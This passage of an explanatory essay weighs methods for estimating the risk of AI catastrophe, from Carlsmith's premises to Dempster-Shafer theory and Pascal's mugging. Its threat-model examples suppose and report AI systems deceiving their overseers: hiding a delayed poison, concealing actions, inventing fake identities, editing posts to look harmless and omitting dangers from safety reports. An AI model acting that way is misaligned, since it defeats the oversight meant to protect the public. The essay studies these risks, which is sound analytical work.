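Every step in the table has a 0.7 chance considered alone, but the chance of at least one catastrophe ranges from 0.06 to 0.71. Giving a probability for each step without explaining how the steps are related leaves out much of what determines the overall chance.

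Real pathways probably have a lot in common. The cancer and Sable scenarios, for instance, both require an AI with a harmful goal and the ability to hide it, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the danger. One step can also make another less likely. A system capable enough to hide a poison might also find a harmless drug that made the poison pointless, and the chance of the whole story could then be below 0.06.

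### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Carlsmith used this method in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the chance of each one, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
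| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

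The estimates multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

Small changes to the estimates can produce such an increase. If the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would double to about 10%, though no single estimate would have changed by more than 12 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own revisions.

His premises are much less detailed than the steps of the drug story. None specifies a weapon or an industry, so a poisoned medicine, an engineered disease or a slow takeover of the economy could each make the fifth premise true. The product therefore covers many pathways, although it leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to kill.

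### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that estimates like this one are usually too low, and call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people don't like giving extreme probabilities. They might say 80% for a step that has a 95% chance, which seems a modest error. But over eight steps, 0.95<sup>8</sup> is about 66%, while 0.8<sup>8</sup> is about 17%. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can divide it into more steps, since readers will probably accept 80% for each one.

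People also forget to take the earlier steps into account. The correct rule for two steps is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*),

and each later step has to assume all the ones before it. To estimate whether regulators would miss the poison, you have to imagine a world where an AI has already planned for years, fooled its owners and designed a compound that no human chemist could make. Regulators would be up against a far better deceiver than any they face today. Someone who pictures an ordinary drug application will give too low a number.

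The last problem is that a catastrophe may happen without some of the story's steps, such as the medicine that nearly everyone takes. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight steps gives the probability of that story only, while the total risk also includes every other route to catastrophe.

The best answer to the critics is that the multiplication rule above is a theorem, so if the result is wrong, either at least one input is wrong or someone is using the product to answer a different question. Calling an estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't identify the wrong input. Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too low still has to say which premise should have a higher probability, or which other route to catastrophe Carlsmith should have included.

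The same habits can also make a risk look too high. Suppose someone lists 20 independent ways that AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 3% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is then about 46%. If the right figure for each were 0.1%, the chance would be about 2%. People who are reluctant to give probabilities above 95% may be just as reluctant to give ones below 1%, and over a long list of pathways the resulting overestimates can add up to a large total.

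### Multiplying the safeguards instead

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful systems appear, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

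Humanity survives if any one of these four safeguards works, so destruction requires all four to fail. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. A ninefold difference in the estimated chance that each safeguard fails therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the estimated chance of destruction.

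Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is too confident, because each safeguard has its own problems. Companies are putting a lot of money and talent into AI, which makes a scientific barrier less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country could gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and monitoring would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the first two safeguards together have an 80% chance of saving us, the other two need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

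This figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and they also count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

Their method does make it easier to see what a low estimate requires. You could get the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in Rosenberg and colleagues' project by giving each of the four safeguards about an 81% chance of working, and the worried experts' 20% by giving each about a 33% chance. This translation is rough, because the project used a narrower definition of catastrophe and an earlier deadline. An 81% chance for each safeguard sounds less extreme than a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, and people can argue about why a ban or a monitoring system deserves 81% or 33%.

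Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. It seems fair to ask sceptics for reasons. But people sometimes survive dangers in ways nobody predicted, so a sceptic who can't defend any of the four safeguards could still be right.

Both methods multiply probabilities, but leaving out a pathway to catastrophe makes the estimated risk too low, while leaving out a way of surviving makes it too high. Cappelen and colleagues accept that someone could add a category for other survival stories. If that category had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the other four had failed, the 6.25% risk would fall to about 3.1%.

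### How the list changes the answer

In 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published *support theory*, which helps explain why people's estimates depend on what somebody has chosen to list. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem to have different amounts of evidence behind them. If *s*(*A*) is the support someone sees for description *A*, and *s*(*B*) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

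*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People usually judge an event to be more likely when its parts are listed. For example, they tend to give a higher total probability for death from heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause than for death from natural causes, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The listed parts remind them of cases that the general description doesn't bring to mind.

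An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper shows how much such reminders can help. Students given a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing" found 6.4 on average, while those asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter found only 2.9. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second group had more words to choose from but a less helpful clue.

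Listing the possible causes of a catastrophe shouldn't change its probability, because a list such as "an engineered disease, a war or anything else" covers every cause. A detailed scenario such as "a disease that an AI engineers in a secret laboratory" should be less probable than a catastrophe of any kind, because it covers only one cause. Either kind of description can make the danger seem more likely.

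A person who sees one unit of support for an AI catastrophe and nine for humanity avoiding one would put the risk at 10%. If she then reads a list of pathways to catastrophe, such as the five kinds of omnicide that Critch and Tsimerman describe, and it doubles the support she sees for a catastrophe, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If she instead reads a list of survival stories, and it doubles the support she sees for avoiding a catastrophe, her estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

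Either change could be reasonable if the list told her about something she hadn't considered, as Tarleton said of the invasion of Poland. But if she already knew about everything on it, only the wording has changed. She can check by making one estimate from a list of pathways and another from a list of safeguards, with "anything else" at the end of each. If she gets 18% from one and 5% from the other, she should work out why they differ before reporting either number.

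## Possible, plausible and probable: judging without direct evidence

Someone who gets 18% from one list and 5% from the other may have no evidence that favours either number. She can still make the weaker claim that an AI catastrophe is possible or plausible. But people use "possible" for anything from a story that has no internal contradictions to an event that experts think may well happen, so she has to say which kind of possibility she means.

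| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The description doesn't contradict itself | A drug kills people who have never been near it |
| Consistent with current knowledge | Nothing we know rules it out | A drug does no harm for ten years, then kills everyone who took it |
| Supported by a known mechanism | We know of a process that could bring it about | An AI system hides its actions from people who could stop it |
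| Probable | The evidence gives us good reason to expect it | A company gives a system a target that differs from what the company wants |

A story can't rank higher than its lowest-ranked step. AI agents have already hidden their actions from people, but the cancer-drug scenario also needs the delayed poison, so the story is at best consistent with current knowledge. It may rank even lower, because steps that are possible separately can be impossible together. For example, you could be in Paris or Tokyo at noon tomorrow, but not in both. A how-possibly explanation raises a claim to the third grade only if the mechanism it describes is real.

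"Plausible" has no agreed place in this table. Hopster, who writes about how moral values might change in future, argues that possibilities with no serious chance of coming true are a distraction, so scenarios should meet some standard of plausibility. But there has been little work on what that standard should be.

The philosopher Gregor Betz looked at a similar problem in climate forecasting, where scientists often can't give reliable probabilities. If they list only the futures that somebody has shown to be possible, they will leave out surprises, but if they include every future that nobody has ruled out, many of those could never happen. Betz proposed reporting the two kinds of possibility separately. An AI agent that invents fake people to get its way would go on the list of things shown to be possible, because AISI has seen one do it, while the delayed poison would go on the list of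 things nobody has ruled out.

### Hansson's tests

People often treat the second list as a reason to act. They argue that because a technology can lead to a disaster, nobody should develop it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a *mere possibility argument*, because its only reason for action is that nobody has ruled the outcome out. His subject was nanotechnology, which critics thought might produce self-replicating machines that replace humanity, and enthusiasts thought might eradicate major diseases. He noticed that each side recognized how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

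Hansson accepts some of these arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop him, even if nobody has any reason to think it is, because he loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson's other example is close to the cancer drug case. Somebody wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry medicine to the right organ, because they might turn out to be severely toxic after years of use. He finds this much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and patients could therefore lose a great deal if the research stops.

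People can also invent any number of such arguments. Almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in a war, but so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests to sort the useful arguments from the useless ones.

To apply the *test of alternative effects*, we check whether the same action could just as easily have an opposite effect that matters as much. Somebody might argue that AI shouldn't design medicines because one of them might kill everyone. But an AI-designed medicine might also stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If we have no more reason to expect one than the other, the argument gives no reason against AI designing medicines, though this doesn't show that AI should design them.

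The *test of alternative causes* is whether the bad outcome would be just as possible without the action. Human chemists could also make a drug with an unexpected delayed effect, so the risk of an accidental poison isn't a special reason to keep AI out of drug design. A poison that the system deliberately hides is different because, although a human chemist could plan one too, few companies would let a single chemist design a drug, run all the experiments on it and report the results unchecked. We also now have some evidence that AI agents conceal things, so this is no longer a mere possibility.

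Only a narrower argument passes both tests, which is that a company shouldn't let a system run the safety tests on its own products. The opposite possibility, that independent tests would cause a disaster, is much harder to take seriously.

In a footnote, Hansson also lists some signs that a possibility deserves closer attention: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, or it disturbs a complex system that is in balance. The cancer drug has all of these features, since it is a new compound that changes the chemistry of nearly every human body, and nobody can undo the deaths. But a safe cancer preventative would have most of them too, so the criteria are useful for deciding what to investigate but not for predicting the result. They can also help in choosing precautions, such as selling the drug in one country first to limit its effects in space.

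### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show whether it comes from good evidence or a guess. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. If somebody asks for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. If they ask how confident the evidence allows you to be, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star.

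The last two answers have names in Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. *Belief* is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and *Plausibility* is the share that doesn't contradict it. If *s* is the share that supports the claim, *c* the share that contradicts it, and *u* the share that remains unknown, then

*s* + *c* + *u* = 1

Belief = *s*

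Plausibility = 1 − *c* = *s* + *u*

For the die, *s* is 1/6, *c* is 2/6 and *u* is 3/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is *u*, which measures ignorance. If you looked at the other three sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

In the fourth step of the cancer-drug scenario, the system conceals its plan. You can use the same method to judge the claim that a drug-design system would hide a danger from the people checking its work. You might give a share of 0.2 to evidence for the claim, such as the agent that edited its old posts to look harmless, and 0.3 to evidence against it, such as the tests in which leading models didn't sabotage research. The remaining 0.5 is unknown, because the evidence comes from other kinds of task. Belief is then 0.2 and Plausibility 0.7. If researchers ran an experiment with mice and the agents reported every danger honestly,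 you might move 0.3 from unknown to contradicting, which would lower Plausibility to 0.4 and leave Belief at 0.2.

These numbers and the following ones for the delayed poison are invented. Nobody has made such a compound, so you might put *s* at 0. Few people have tried to show that it's impossible, so you might put *c* at only 0.1. Belief is then 0 and Plausibility is 0.9. Hardly anyone would call the poison "plausible" in everyday English, but its Plausibility is higher than that of concealment because we know less about it, and a high Plausibility may reflect only a lack of investigation.

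CSET wants policymakers to also ask, about any AI risk, how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would distinguish an expert who says 10% after studying the subject for years from one who says 10% because they have no idea and want to sound cautious.

*A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Wang, 1994) describes a serious problem with using the theory to combine many pieces of evidence. For example, a drug might help 51% of patients. Each patient it helps gives a little support, say 0.1, to the claim that the drug works, and each patient it doesn't help gives the same support to the opposite claim. After 1,000 patients, 510 of them helped, the theory's standard rule gives a Belief of about 0.89. After 10,000 patients in the same proportion, Belief is almost exactly 1. A drug that helped 99% of patients would end up with the same Belief.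 As evidence accumulates, the rule usually moves Belief towards 0 or 1, depending on which side has more evidence, instead of towards the true chance.

This doesn't undermine CSET's two questions, which don't require combining evidence by that rule, but it is a good reason not to apply the formula to hundreds of AI incidents and report the result as the risk. A simpler difficulty is that somebody has to decide what share of the evidence about AI a fake identity on a software forum represents, whereas you can count the six equal sides of a die.

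### When the argument itself may be wrong

A precise calculation can hide ignorance too. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, this is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the chance we want is

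*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

In their example, the report's argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be that the report's argument was flawed.

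Most reports probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. The error may be in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

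The correction works in both directions. The table below assumes that an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 20% if the argument is flawed. Both numbers are invented.

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for flaws |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 99.99% | 92% |

The moderate estimate hardly changes. The reassuring one rises about 200-fold, and in the most pessimistic one, humanity's chance of survival rises from one in 10,000 to about 8%. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy has given the estimate in this last row, a 99.99% chance of doom. Anyone who defends a number that close to 100%, or equally close to 0%, must be almost certain that the argument behind it contains no mistake. But people may have already allowed for mistakes in their estimates, and applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice.

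The formula can also make baseless fears look credible. An argument that a new sandwich won't end the world could be flawed, but the sandwich would still be harmless. A flaw in a reassuring argument removes a reason for confidence without adding a reason for fear. In the table's first row, if the risk given a flawed argument were 0.1% instead of 20%, the overall figure would be only about 0.02%. The result therefore depends mostly on the risk given a flawed argument, which the argument itself can't provide.

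Independent arguments help more. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

There is no agreed way to find the missing number, or most of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should therefore ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they go through the three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

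One way to judge how probable a scenario is without direct evidence is to count similar cases, as insurers do when they price a policy from the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animals and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison provides much evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

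Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers very close to zero. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, as saying that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

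A good record on elections or benchmarks is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction, although a good record is usually why we trust a forecaster who has no theory. Mistakes about rare events also barely affect forecasters' scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart, you would have to score about a hundred million forecasts by one common method, or a trillion by another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk by a factor of 10,000 and still get an excellent score.

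They also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out the reasons for expecting underestimates, which they find less persuasive, because they think the people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That view of the burden of proof is defensible, but the omission means we can't tell from the essay whether the published numbers are too high overall.

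*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that giving probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who was right, and that probabilities complement methods such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of forecasts about AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not of forecasts of extinction, because nobody will ever score them.

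I think numbers also help to show what people mean, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples illustrates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a sign that people attach wildly different meanings to the same number. But if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

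A reader of the essay raised a different problem. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody does anything, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such starting point, because there is no risk without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A government deciding on a law needs to know how much the law would change the risk, and it couldn't learn that from even a perfect estimate of the total risk.

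### Speculative risks

In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a *speculative risk*, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research might tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but that number only reflected how imprecisely they had measured its path. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% risk of nuclear war over ten years, which reflects a future that nobody can know, and which further observation is unlikely to settle.

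The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Somebody with perfect knowledge of the future would also put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%. Ordinary forecasters disagree strongly about it, and on Metaculus the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. An unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also change the estimate a great deal. The project accepts that AI is the harder case, but only by degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

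The project also suspects that calling a risk "speculative" is a way of dismissing it, and objects to the idea that when you are very uncertain, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe". It admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend this. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, by funding research on risks and monitoring how AI fails in use.

So the label can support the opposite conclusion. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it more carefully, because a few more observations could show whether anyone needed to act. If research could also show whether misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, that research is unusually valuable. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because what people decide to build during the research can change the risk from AI but not an asteroid's path.

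### What 81 papers assume

One way to judge a risk without direct evidence is to examine the quality of the arguments for it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of academic papers in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only briefly, they had 81 left. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper to identify its assumptions about AI, probability and society.

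They found a fragmented field with many bold claims and little support. Some papers relied on models of accelerating growth or on speculative calculations of when AI would reach a tipping point. Many defined AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test or contests such as board games, which made a machine escaping human control look like the next stage of a competition. Others tied the danger to consciousness, including one that assumed AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers considered who owns the computers, how institutions would use the systems, or how much power large technology companies already have.

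Bareis and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions that would have to exist first. The cancer-drug scenario partly meets this standard, because the catastrophe begins with a company giving its software more and more freedom. It also doesn't require a conscious machine, so the weakness of arguments about machine consciousness doesn't make it less plausible.

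The review acknowledges that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate this debate, which means it excluded much of the material that people argue about. Its search was also done well before the incidents of 2026. The review is openly critical of the movement it studies, describing some of its claims as "sensationalist and alarmist", and a reviewer with other sympathies might have judged some papers more kindly.

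Even if they are right about all 81 papers, bad arguments for a conclusion don't make it false. In CSET's terms, finding that a piece of supporting evidence is worthless should lower your Belief in a catastrophe but not its Plausibility, because you haven't found any evidence against it.

### Acting without a reliable number

The usual rule for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the pharmaceutical company is deciding whether to test its drug for another year. If the drug would prevent 70% of the almost 10 million cancer deaths a year, the delay could cost 7 million lives. If the drug is secretly a poison that would kill all 8 billion people, and the extra year would certainly reveal this, then testing saves more lives on average whenever the chance of poison is above

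7 million / 8 billion ≈ 1 in 1,100.

If the calculation also counts people who would never be born, and extinction would prevent a thousand times as many future lives, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The evidence about the drug hasn't changed, but the company should now delay because of a danger it has almost no reason to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning of people who put no limit on the value of the future to Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists makes belief the best bet.

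In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's wager without infinities, which he called *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's retelling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal thinks this is very unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. Even multiplied by the tiny chance that the mugger will deliver, that reward is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. If policymakers reasoned this way, whoever described the worst catastrophe would decide policy, however unlikely that catastrophe was.

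Hansson's test of alternative effects offers one solution. If Pascal has only a bare possibility to go on, it is also possible that another stranger will reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". It compares the situation to the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials, and adds that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts a figure such as 10%, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the figure is a guess. It also applies only to the total risk from AI. The chance of the cancer-drug scenario may well be tiny, so demanding a large sacrifice to prevent that exact scenario is rather like the mugging.

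Precaution avoids the need for a numerical estimate by putting off a technology until somebody has shown that it's safe. If the cancer drug is harmless, delaying it could lead to millions of deaths a year. Speculative scenarios can also take up attention. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that this has happened in the ethics of brain science, where the attention could have gone to problems affecting patients.

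Precaution can also create new dangers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products relying on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Windows. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict. They want early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity.

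The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures and regards Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, but the two sides disagree about what to do when the two goals conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage companies to release models openly, though they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The project doubts that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond to a shock. It points out that a government can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the earlier essay suggested that, to be fair to both sides, the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

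Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to identify the large-scale risks of their most advanced models, including loss of human control, and to develop "systemic risk scenarios" for each risk. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be appropriate, which leaves a lot to judgement.

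Companies will use these scenarios as threat models, so the scenarios have to help someone find a fault in a model. If a company wrote about a toxin that takes effect after ten years, its engineers would have nothing to test before the model's release. They could test much more with a scenario in which a research agent leaves liver damage out of its report.
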